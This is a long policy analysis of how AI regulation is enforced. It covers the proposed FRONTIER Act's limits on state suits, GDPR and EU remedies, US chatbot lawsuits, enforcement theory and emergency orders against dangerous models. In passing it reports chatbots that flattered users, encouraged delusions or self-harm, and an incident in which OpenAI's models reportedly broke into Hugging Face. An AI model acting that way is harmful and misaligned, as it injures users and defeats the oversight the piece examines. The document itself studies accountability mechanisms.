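Suppose the July bill has become law and Ohio has opted in. A developer's safety plan commits it to testing every new model for cyberattack skills before staff use the model. The developer skips the test for one model, which staff then use for 100 days. Ohio sues on 1 March 2029. If each day counts as a violation, the maximum penalty is $100 million.

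The Justice Department considers the case a nuisance. On 1 April it files its own suit over the same missed test, and on 1 June it settles for $2 million and a promise to run the test in future.

The bill clearly requires the court to pause the part of Ohio's case that concerns the missed test in April, even if the federal complaint is weak or Ohio has already done most of the work. The pause has no time limit. The Justice Department has a right to join Ohio's case, but the bill gives Ohio no right to join the federal one, so Ohio would have to ask the judge for permission under the ordinary rules of court.

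What happens in June is a matter of inference, because the bill deals with only one way for the federal case to end. Ohio's case revives if the court dismisses the federal one "without a binding resolution on the merits". The outcome may therefore depend on the form of the settlement:

- **Dismissal without prejudice** leaves the Justice Department free to sue again. It resolves nothing, so Ohio's case should resume.
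- **Dismissal with prejudice** gives up the federal claim for good. Courts usually treat this as a judgment on the merits, even if no judge has looked at the evidence, and the developer would argue that Ohio's case must stay frozen.
- **A consent decree** is a court order containing the terms the two sides agreed. It binds them, and the case ends in a judgment rather than a dismissal, so the bill's condition for reviving Ohio's case is probably not met.

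The developer is paying to end the dispute, so it would be unlikely to accept a dismissal without prejudice. Federal agencies sometimes give up claims for good. In February 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped, with prejudice, a six-week-old case against the bank Capital One over its savings accounts. New York sued the bank over the same accounts in May. If New York had sued first, under a clause like the FRONTIER Act's, Capital One could have argued that the Bureau's dismissal ended the state's case too.

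Ohio could reasonably answer that the bill pauses its case "during the pendency" of the federal one, and no federal case is pending after 1 June. The bar on new state suits also ends when the federal case does, so a state that had never sued could apparently file on 2 June. Congress probably did not mean to treat Ohio worse for suing sooner.

If that argument succeeded, the developer would say that the federal settlement also binds Ohio, because both governments were enforcing the same law for the public. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment normally binds only the parties to the case. One exception covers people whose interests a party adequately represented. Ohio would have to persuade a judge that a department that never wanted the case had not adequately represented the state. Ohio might win, but it could spend a year or more on these questions before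 anyone examined the missed test.

Ohio could continue its case over violations missing from the federal complaint, such as a late incident report, and could sue again if the developer skipped another test after the settlement. It could also sue under its consumer protection law if the developer had misled Ohio customers about its testing. But the Justice Department receives a copy of Ohio's complaint and could include every federal claim in its own.

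A developer sued by a state might therefore do best to ask the Justice Department to sue it too. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, complained that the June draft would give large technology companies "the power to shape enforcement through the courts", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The pause in the July bill would give them one way to do that.

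### Why pause a state's case at all?

Without a pause, a developer could face the same accusation many times. If 30 states and the Justice Department each sought $1 million a day for one missed test, the total would be $31 million a day, and the bill contains no overall cap. Two courts could also order incompatible changes to the same safety plan. Each extra case would give more lawyers access to details of a model's dangerous abilities, which is a risk when those details could help someone misuse the model.

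These are good reasons to coordinate the cases, and a federal department is the obvious coordinator. But the bill prevents duplication only where a state's case overlaps with a federal one. If the Justice Department stays out, 30 states could still sue over the same test. The bill's main effect is therefore to give the Justice Department control. Congress may have assumed that judges would combine the state cases.

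A narrower rule could address most of the same concerns. The court could pause the state's case but hear the state before approving any federal settlement. It could lift the pause if the Justice Department stopped pursuing the federal case, and subtract what the developer had already paid from any later penalty.

### What states have done with existing law

The nurse in Ohio would still depend on the general laws that attorneys general already use against AI companies, because the bill's duties concern only catastrophic risks.

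In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. They asked the companies to commit by mid-January to safeguards such as independent audits. Such a letter has no legal force, but it makes it harder for a company to claim later that it did not know of the problem.

In June 2026 a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, which a court can enforce if the company refuses. It can show states what the company knew and when, information they often lack in AI cases. The subpoena does not establish that OpenAI broke any law.

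States moved quickly on Grok. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January 2026, while users were still making sexual images of real people with it, and two days later sent xAI a demand to stop. Arizona also opened an inquiry, and 35 attorneys general wrote to the company later that month. None of them needed to show that the FTC had failed to act. X restricted Grok's image feature in mid-January, but European regulators were also pressing it to act, so it is unclear how much the states contributed.

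Cases against smaller companies have produced clearer results. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records, over the company's claims about how rarely the tool made mistakes. Pieces agreed to describe the tool's accuracy and risks more honestly but paid no penalty. In 2025 Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million from Earnest, a student lender, partly because its automated lending model risked discriminating against Black and Hispanic applicants. Kentucky sued the chatbot company Character.AI in January 2026 over harm to children.

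The most important result for a frontier developer came from charity law. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, so the company needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring in 2025. The attorneys general obtained commitments that the non-profit would keep control and that its safety committee could stop a model's release. California also secured a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state. That promise is unrelated to safety and shows that an attorney general in a developer's home state may have other interests in the company.

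The two offices had this influence because OpenAI wanted something from them. An attorney general investigating an ordinary company would first have to find a violation, which is hard under general laws if the company has been careless but has not yet harmed anyone.

### How California and New York enforce their frontier laws

California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, fills part of that gap. Since January 2026 the state's attorney general has been able to seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a safety plan, follow it or report a serious incident. Incident reports go to the state's emergency services office, and employees can sue over retaliation for reporting dangers, but only the attorney general can seek the penalties. California therefore also has no fallback for penalties if the attorney general does not act.

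An early complaint under the law concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its own plan required for models with strong cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that the plan required the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

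This dispute shows a limit of any law that requires developers to follow their own plans. A developer with a vague plan is harder to prosecute than one with a precise plan, even if the developer with the vague plan takes less care. The FRONTIER Act would reduce the problem if the Commerce Department wrote demanding minimum standards, because every attorney general who had opted in could then enforce them.

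New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to collect developers' reports and write rules. If the office can recruit the staff, it could give the attorney general specialist help that California's law does not provide.

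The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft also differed from the state laws in its penalty structure. The July bill's daily penalties could make a long violation far more expensive than under California's law, which does not expressly count each day separately. A state might therefore prefer to sue under the federal Act if it were confident of keeping control of its case.

### Do states have the staff and the independence?

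Few attorneys general employ people who can evaluate a frontier model. Their offices can pool staff, as they did against Navient, or hire private law firms for a share of the money recovered. Texas hired outside firms for its case over Meta's use of facial recognition and obtained $1.4 billion in 2024, after about two and a half years. But private firms want large payments, and a case to make a developer rerun a safety test may not produce one. The FRONTIER Act does not specify whether a state keeps the penalties it wins.

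States need much less expertise to enforce some of the bill's duties than others. Any competent attorney general's office could prove that a developer published no plan or reported an incident a week late. Judging whether a test was good enough would be harder, especially from a redacted report. California, New York and perhaps a few other large states would probably bring the difficult cases, with smaller states joining them.

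Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and many attorneys general later run for governor. This gives them a reason to act when federal officials do not, but also a reason to choose cases that attract attention. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, on the theory that the rankings might deceive consumers. Supporters of the pause could fairly cite this as a case where a federal check on state enforcement would be welcome.

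An attorney general from the president's party may hesitate to sue a developer that the administration supports. But attorneys general from both parties sent the letters of 2025 and 2026, and any one of around 50 offices can sue even if the others decline. This is the main strength of having many enforcers, and the pause weakens it by letting one reluctant department stop all of them at once.

The attorneys general do not seem to think existing law is enough. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 urged Congress to immediately create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) gives a lower count, perhaps because attorneys general from outside the 50 states often sign such letters.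 The request is compatible with the 2025 letter from attorneys general opposing the moratorium if the new framework lets them finish the cases they start.

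## Complainants and courts when no authority acts

If no authority acts on the Dublin chatbot, the teacher in Lyon and the nurse in Ohio can still sue the company. The teacher can also sue the data protection authority to make it handle her complaint.

### Suing the authority for its silence

Article 78(2) of the GDPR lets the teacher sue the authority if it fails to handle her complaint or tells her nothing about it for three months. She does not have to prove that the company broke the law, because the case concerns only the authority's inaction. If she complained on 10 December 2026 and heard nothing, she could sue from 10 March 2027.

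She would have to sue in the authority's own country. Although she complained in France, Article 78(2) refers to the authority competent to handle the case, which probably means the Irish one. She would need Irish lawyers and would risk paying the authority's costs if she lost. If she won, the judge could order the authority to deal with her complaint, but would normally let the authority choose the remedy.

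A suit of this kind helped to move a stalled complaint against the music service Spotify. On 18 January 2019 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Austria that Spotify had not fully answered a user's request for his data. The complaint went to the Swedish authority, IMY, because Spotify has its EU headquarters in Stockholm, according to PPC Land's *Stockholm court upholds Spotify's €5.4 million fine for data transparency failures*. Three years later IMY had still not decided the complaint.

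Swedish law allows a party to demand a decision after six months, and the authority then has four weeks to respond. IMY rejected the user's demand, saying that it was already running its own investigation into Spotify and that he was not a party to it. The Stockholm administrative court held that IMY could not exclude him from an investigation into his own complaint (EDRi's *GDPR Rights in Sweden*). On 12 June 2023, nearly four and a half years after the complaint, IMY fined Spotify 58 million kronor, about €5 million, and ordered it to comply with the request for access (EDPB's *IMY issues an administrative fine against Spotify for shortcomings regarding transparency* (2023)).

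IMY might have fined Spotify anyway, since its own investigation was under way. The user also succeeded largely because Swedish law entitles a party to a decision, not just a progress report. Complainants in other countries depend on their own procedural law for such a right.

### Suing the company in Europe

The one-stop-shop limits what other authorities can do but does not bind courts. Article 79 of the GDPR lets the teacher sue the company in the country where she lives, so a French judge could hear her case even though the Irish authority leads on the complaint. Article 82 lets her claim compensation, including for distress. In a Hungarian case in January 2023, the Court of Justice held that a person can pursue a complaint and a lawsuit at the same time.

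In a *representative action*, an organisation sues on behalf of a group of people. A 2020 EU directive requires every member state to let approved non-profit bodies, such as consumer associations, bring these actions against companies. An approved body can seek compensation or an injunction, which is a court order to stop the conduct. To get an injunction, it does not have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company was careless. The directive covers breaches of the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act, so an approved body could ask a court to enforce the ban on undressing systems if the AI Office did not.

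The directive protects consumers, however, and the company could argue that the teacher is not a consumer of its product because she never used the chatbot. The GDPR's own rule on representation would suit her better because it covers anyone whose data a company processes.

### The Cologne court and Meta's AI training

The best-known attempt to stop AI training this way failed. On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that on 27 May it would start the training on public posts that it had postponed in 2024. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April (heise online, *Urgent decision*) and asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction on 12 May (CR-online timeline, 2025).

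The association argued that the training would break the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Instead of asking for consent, Meta had relied on its *legitimate interests*, a legal basis that requires weighing a company's interests against those of the people affected. Under the Digital Markets Act, the association argued that Meta would be combining data from two of its services without consent (Wojtas and Mecklenburg, *Use of personal data for AI Training does not violate DMA*).

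The court refused the injunction on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start. It thought Meta's interests outweighed those of users and gave weight to the EU's ambition to lead in AI. It also considered the intrusion fairly mild, given Meta's safeguards, and thought it unlikely that anyone would suffer a specific disadvantage (BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*). Meta had developed these safeguards in talks with the Irish authority, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). The court found no combination of data under the Digital Markets Act, because Meta would not link one person's information across the two services.

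The judges were least certain about sensitive information, such as health details, in posts about other people. They assumed that the GDPR's ban on using such data applied only once the person concerned had asked Meta to remove it. They said they would put the question to the Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial, according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. The assumption is a problem for someone without a Facebook account, who may never learn that a cousin's post mentions her illness and so may never ask Meta to remove it.

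Meta began training as planned, although Hamburg's data protection commissioner remained critical, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025). In August 2025 another German court, in Schleswig, refused a Dutch foundation's similar application because the foundation had waited too long for the matter to be urgent. The legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch has since raised serious concerns about how the Cologne court handled the case (FAU's *Blogged*, 2025). No full trial appears to have followed, so the question about sensitive data has not reached the Court of Justice by this route.

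The ruling is weak evidence that the training was lawful, because the Cologne court had only eleven days and made a provisional assessment. It more strongly suggests that a lead authority's view can matter a great deal even in a lawsuit that bypasses that authority. The judges noted that their assessment matched the Irish authority's. If the Irish authority had called the training unlawful, the association would have had a far easier case.

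### Where the American suits stand

Americans who sue chatbot companies rely mainly on tort law (civil wrongs such as negligence) and state consumer law. They most often claim *product liability*, which can require a maker to compensate people harmed by a defective design or a missing warning. By 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026).

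The most important ruling so far came in a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, alleging that Character.AI's chatbot app had caused his death. The defendants argued that the Constitution's protection of free speech barred all her claims and that the app was not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She accepted that the app was a product for claims about design defects, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

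The nurse could use that distinction to argue that a chatbot without safeguards against digitally undressing people is badly designed. But product liability usually requires a physical injury, so she might do better with a claim for invasion of privacy.

The Garcia case never reached trial. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and Garcia dropped the case with prejudice on 15 October, so she cannot bring it again. Three other family suits against Character.AI ended the same way that month. On 12 October the company had filed for bankruptcy and begun looking for a buyer, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Bankruptcy automatically halts most private claims against a company. A state's enforcement case can usually continue,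 although the state may not be able to collect any money it wins.

OpenAI now faces far more of these suits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued it in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. In February 2026 a San Francisco court consolidated twelve cases against the company (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026), and the litigation could last for years.

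The family of a 36-year-old Florida man has filed the first wrongful-death suit against Google over its Gemini chatbot, according to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*.

### Did a lawsuit change a chatbot before a regulator did?

The Raine case is the best candidate for a private lawsuit that prompted a company to change its safeguards before a regulator stepped in. On 26 August 2025, the day the family sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). A week later it promised parental controls within a month, and it launched them by 29 September (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death*, 2025). The FTC did not open its inquiry into chatbots and children until 11 September. Florida became the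 first state to sue OpenAI over such harms in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

The Raines' lawsuit probably sped up OpenAI's parental controls, but it is impossible to tell by how much. OpenAI said on 2 September that the work "has already been underway" (OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025)). It was also under pressure from 44 attorneys general, who had warned AI companies about harm to children the day before the Raines sued. No court ordered the controls, so OpenAI could weaken them without breaching any judgment.

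Another suit produced a court order within days. On 9 April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. At an emergency hearing the following Monday, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The order addressed only the risk this man posed to her and did not require OpenAI to change the model.

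### What keeps people out of court

American plaintiffs' firms often work for a share of the damages. Hagens Berman, which represents the estate in one of the cases against OpenAI, charges nothing unless it wins. That makes a wrongful-death suit affordable for a family, but a firm would have less reason to take the nurse's case if her main loss was humiliation. In much of Europe the losing side pays the winner's costs, so an individual or a small association suing Meta takes a serious financial risk.

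**Proof of individual harm** is difficult even when someone has died. OpenAI says the Raines' son had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). A jury would have to decide whether he would have lived without the chatbot. The teacher's case is simpler because the picture is itself the harm, but she still has to show which chatbot made it and, under the GDPR, prove both a breach and some damage.

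Families often have the chat logs, but the company holds the records of how it trained and tested the model. American courts can order the company to hand over those records, though much of the material may stay hidden from the public. An unredacted version of Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI became public only in October 2026, nine months after the state sued (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*).

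European courts have traditionally given claimants less access to a company's files. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, should help by allowing a court to order disclosure and to presume that the product is defective if the company refuses. The rules cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, which could include the teacher's if a doctor diagnosed it.

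Harm that has not happened yet is the hardest to bring to court. The stalking case succeeded because the danger came from a known man and threatened a known woman. OpenAI is defending a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University by arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If a frontier developer skips a test for cyberattack skills, there is usually no victim who could sue until an attack takes place. A representative action for an injunction needs no victim, but the Cologne association still lost, partly because the judges could not foresee a specific disadvantage.

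### Are private suits harder to capture?

A company that persuades a regulator not to act may end every case the regulator could have brought. It cannot end the cases of 50 families this way, because each family decides for itself whether to continue. No minister can tell the families to wait for a trade deal, and no agency can pause their cases by filing its own.

In December 2025 the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother, sued OpenAI in federal court. His mother's estate was already suing OpenAI in a California state court. OpenAI tried to have the federal case held back, arguing that the two cases were too similar for both to go ahead. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case proceed because he doubted that the state case would resolve it (Courthouse News).

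One objection to relying on private lawsuits is that a company can pay plaintiffs to drop them. Character.AI's settlements were part of what one plaintiff's court filing called a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants", and the terms of Garcia's do not appear in the court's public record, according to Moen. The public does not know whether the company promised any safety changes. No higher court will decide in Garcia's case whether a chatbot's output is speech, a question that matters to every later plaintiff. Garcia and the other families did not owe the public disclosure or a ruling, and nobody can blame them for settling, but a regulator that settled so quietly would at least have to answer to a parliament.

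Private suits still have some use as a fallback even when they end in secret settlements. A settlement binds only the people who sign it, and the Character.AI cases did not stop dozens of others from suing OpenAI. Garcia's complaint and Judge Conway's ruling are public, so other lawyers can build on them. But a company with enough money can settle its weakest cases and fight only those it expects to win, which would leave a record of rulings tilted in its favour.

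A settlement can stay private even after a judge approves it. A California probate court approved the Character.AI agreement in July 2026, but courts that approve settlements for children and estates mainly protect those claimants, not other users. The EU's directive on representative actions goes a little further by requiring that a court review any settlement over compensation and that the consumers concerned be told about it. American legislatures could require companies to publish any safety commitments they make in settlements with families, while keeping the payments and the families' details private.

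## What makes a threat of escalation credible

A company that expects its regulator to do nothing will not change its conduct just because a statute allows someone else to step in. Its lawyers will ask who can start the escalation, how long the next body has to act, and whether it must act.

### Five kinds of trigger

Another body can step in when the first-line regulator misses a deadline, or when regulators of the same rank object to what it proposes. It can also step in when an outside expert raises an alert, or when a harmful event has happened or is an urgent danger. A central body may be free to take a case without waiting for anything to go wrong.

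The table compares the triggers in EU law with those in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026 that Congress has not passed.

| Kind | Trigger | Who pulls it | Time limit | Must the next body act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed deadline | GDPR: no answer to a formal request for assistance | The authority that asked | 1 month | It may impose a ban at home; if asked, the Board must decide within 2 weeks |
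| Missed deadline | GDPR from April 2027: draft still late after an extension | An authority that gave a warning | Up to 27 months | It may take temporary measures at home |
| Missed deadline | GDPR: complainant hears nothing | The complainant | 3 months | A court must hear her claim |
| Missed deadline | DSA: home regulator gives a late or inadequate answer | The Board | 2 months to answer, then 2 for the Commission | The Commission must assess the case but can only ask for a review |
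| Peers | GDPR: disputed draft decision | Any authority concerned | 4 weeks to object, then up to 2½ months | The Board must decide |
| Peers | AI Act: objection to one country's ban | Any other member state | 3 months to object, or 30 days for a banned practice | The Commission must decide |
| Expert alert | AI Act: risk from a model | The scientific panel | None | The Commission may act |
| Expert alert | FRONTIER Act: imminent catastrophic risk | A licensed auditor | 72 hours to refer | The Commerce Secretary may act |
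| Harmful event | GDPR: urgent danger to people's rights | Any authority concerned | National measures last up to 3 months | If asked, the Board must decide within 2 weeks |
| Harmful event | FRONTIER Act: critical safety incident | The developer, by reporting it | 72 hours to report | The Commerce Department must review the report and may order a new assessment |
| Free choice | DSA: case against a very large platform | The Commission | None | The Commission may act |
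| Free choice | AI Act: request about a system the AI Office supervises | A national authority | 4 months | The AI Office must answer with reasons but may decline |
| Free choice | FRONTIER Act: federal suit over a violation a state is pursuing | The Justice Department | None | The department may sue; the court must then pause the state's claims |

State attorneys general who sue under their own state's laws are not in the table, because they need no trigger.

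The next body in line must decide a company's case mainly when a regulator has already acted. For example, the data protection board votes on a draft decision, and the Commission settles a dispute about a national ban. If the first-line regulator has done nothing, the next body is usually free not to act either. Article 59 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Referral to the Commission*, is only slightly stricter, because the Commission must assess a referred case but cannot take it over.

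The best exception is the GDPR's rule on unanswered requests for assistance, which helped Norway against Meta.

Harmful events seem to prompt more action from legislators than from regulators. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A month later, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act was pressing for a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Congress had passed neither bill by early December. An incident makes it much easier to persuade people that the risk is real, but it commits nobody to a response unless a law already specifies who must respond.

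### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known theory of escalation comes from "The Benign Big Gun", a chapter of Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They recommend an *enforcement pyramid*, in which a regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion and moves up to warnings, penalties and finally closure only if the company keeps refusing to comply. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

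This is a version of *tit-for-tat*, a game theory strategy in which a player cooperates until the other cheats, then retaliates, and cooperates again as soon as the other does. The political scientist John Scholz had shown that it can suit both sides when the company wants low costs and the regulator wants compliance. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that it also works on companies with other motives. Executives who had been through corporate scandals told Braithwaite and a colleague that they valued their reputation for its own sake, even where bad publicity had cost the company little. Companies that care only about money will exploit a regulator that only persuades, while a regulator that mostly punishes will insult people who were trying to comply, and the industry will learn to fight it in court.

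The pyramid needs several levels. A regulator whose only sanction is to close a company can rarely use it, and the company knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the more sanctions a regulator has in reserve, the more it can achieve by "speaking softly".

Fallback enforcement splits the enforcement pyramid between two bodies, which makes forgiveness harder to promise. The Irish data protection authority can offer a company leniency in return for quick changes, but the Board may overrule it. A company that foresees this has less reason to cooperate early. But a regulator that dislikes confrontation gains a threat it doesn't have to carry out itself, because it can tell the company that it will face the French regulator if it doesn't settle now.

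Braithwaite later proposed a "pyramid of networked escalation" for dealing with powerful corporations, in which a regulator too weak to escalate alone recruits others to add pressure. This version describes fallback enforcement better than the original pyramid does if the first regulator wants help, but it is less useful for understanding a regulator that would prefer others to stay away.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

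Someone also has to notice that the first-line regulator has failed. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for Congress to supervise federal agencies. In a *police patrol*, members of Congress examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. With *fire alarms*, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to complain and investigates their complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols spend time on conduct that has upset nobody and miss violations outside the sample.

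Most fallback powers depend on fire alarms, meaning that someone has to report the harm. This works for the teacher in Lyon, who knows that someone has made a sexual picture of her and can complain, but not for a skipped safety test, which only the developer's own staff may know about until something goes wrong. For such harms, a law needs patrols, meaning regular inspections, or experts with access to the company who can raise the alarm. The FRONTIER Act combines the two, because licensed auditors would assess the largest developers at least every six months and would have to raise the alarm if they found an imminent catastrophe.

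An alarm is also useless if nobody responds. Hall and Miler (2008) note that procedures can reduce the need for legislators to intervene in an agency's decisions but cannot remove it, and that the procedures sometimes work only because a legislator intervenes. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, returned to fire alarms and police patrols because scholars still disagreed about whether delegating decisions to expert agencies means giving up control over them. The person who hears the alarm also has to decide whether to believe it, and its credibility depends heavily on what the person raising it would lose by being wrong. A competitor who complains about a rival's model risks very little, while an employee who complains about their employer's model may be risking a career.

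### A small model of deterrence

Some simple algebra shows how these considerations combine. Let p be the chance that the first-line regulator acts against a violation, and r the chance that the fallback enforcer acts if the first-line regulator does not. A late sanction deters less than a prompt one, so let d be the share of deterrence left after the delay. If the sanction is F, the company faces an expected sanction of:

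F[p + (1 − p)rd]

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured p, r or d for any AI regulator. Suppose a strict regulator acts in 60 percent of cases (p = 0.6) and a lax one in 10 percent (p = 0.1). The fallback enforcer acts in half of the cases that either regulator leaves alone (r = 0.5), and by then 60 percent of the deterrence remains (d = 0.6).

| | Strict regulator | Lax regulator | Saving from moving to the lax one |
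|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 0.60F | 0.10F | 0.50F |
| With a fallback | 0.72F | 0.37F | 0.35F |
| With a fallback, and the strict regulator relaxes to p = 0.4 | 0.58F | 0.37F | 0.21F |

The fallback reduces the reward for forum shopping by the fraction rd, which here is 30 percent. Because r and d multiply, a fallback enforcer that is certain to act can still deter very little. If it always acts, but so late that only a fifth of the deterrence is left, rd is 0.2, lower than the 0.3 for the enforcer in the table. For example, a procedure that takes three years does little to deter a company that replaces its chatbot's model every few months.

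Once a fallback exists, the strict regulator may relax because it expects someone else to catch what it misses. In the bottom row, its chance of acting falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the companies it supervises face an expected sanction of 0.58F, slightly less than the 0.6F they faced before the fallback. With these numbers, deterrence falls below its old level once p drops under about 0.43. The lax regulator's companies still face an expected sanction more than three times as high as before, so the fallback could be worth having overall, but the people whom the strict regulator used to protect would be a little worse off.

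The model also assumes that r is the same everywhere, which favors the fallback. An industry that influences the first-line regulator may also influence the fallback enforcer, and then r would be lowest where p is lowest. If r were 0.1 for the lax regulator's cases and 0.5 for the strict one's, moving to the lax regulator would save about 0.57F, which is more than it would save with no fallback at all.

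### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are a hard case for any theory of escalation, because the bill imposes a demanding duty to warn but no duty to respond to the warning.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover training and a developer's internal use as well as public release. It could also be limited to certain users, purposes or means of access, which would give the secretary some of the intermediate sanctions that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

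Suppose a licensed auditor decides on 1 March 2029 that a developer's newest model could carry out a destructive cyberattack on its own, and that the danger is imminent. The auditor has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. On 6 March the Secretary issues a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and would lapse by 20 April. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must replace the provisional order with a final one, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days unless renewed on a new finding. Violating either order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates one could go to prison for up to ten years.

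This procedure is fast and its sanction is severe, but no deadline starts to run after a referral unless the Secretary decides to issue an order. The bill requires the Secretary to give reasons for issuing an order, but not for declining to issue one. The Secretary must notify Congress within three days of issuing an order and report every six months on how the power has been used, but need not mention referrals that didn't result in an order.

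Nobody else in the federal government could limit the model for the same reason. The bill makes section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, may limit a model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The President could dismiss the Secretary, and the Justice Department could still sue the developer for breaking its own safety plan, but neither would stop the model that week.

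States might be able to do slightly more. The bill's wording suggests that attorneys general who have opted in could receive the auditor's emergency referral, so they might know that the Secretary had ignored it. The exclusivity clause binds only federal officials, so a state court might be able to restrict the model under general law, for example as a public nuisance. The developer would argue that such an order conflicts with the federal procedure, and might well win.

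Exclusivity has a reasonable purpose after the Commerce Department's improvised use of export controls in June 2026. A developer should know which official can stop its model, on what evidence, and how to challenge the order. However, Congress could have provided this and still required the Secretary to respond to a referral.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would make it harder to halt a model. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking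 it. The draft is also meant to prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, which would close the one route that the FRONTIER Act leaves open. Requiring a court's approval is a good protection against a reckless Secretary, but it would not help if the Secretary were passive and never filed the petition.

### Will the auditor raise the alarm?

The developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, expects competition to reward auditors known for good work, and he expects the risk of losing their licence to keep them rigorous. But developers may also prefer auditors known for not causing trouble.

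The licensing rules create the opposite incentive. The department must revoke an auditor's licence if a model the auditor has verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the auditor had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An auditor who wants to keep the licence therefore has a strong reason to put every doubt in writing.

Those written doubts oblige the auditor to refer the matter to the Secretary only if the auditor concludes both that the model's risks outweigh its benefits and that catastrophe is imminent. The pyramid also lacks a level between an ordinary recommendation and an emergency order, because nobody can make the developer carry out the auditor's recommendations. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) similarly complained that developers would decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a high-risk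 model justified the danger, though it credited the bill with letting the government halt deployment afterwards.

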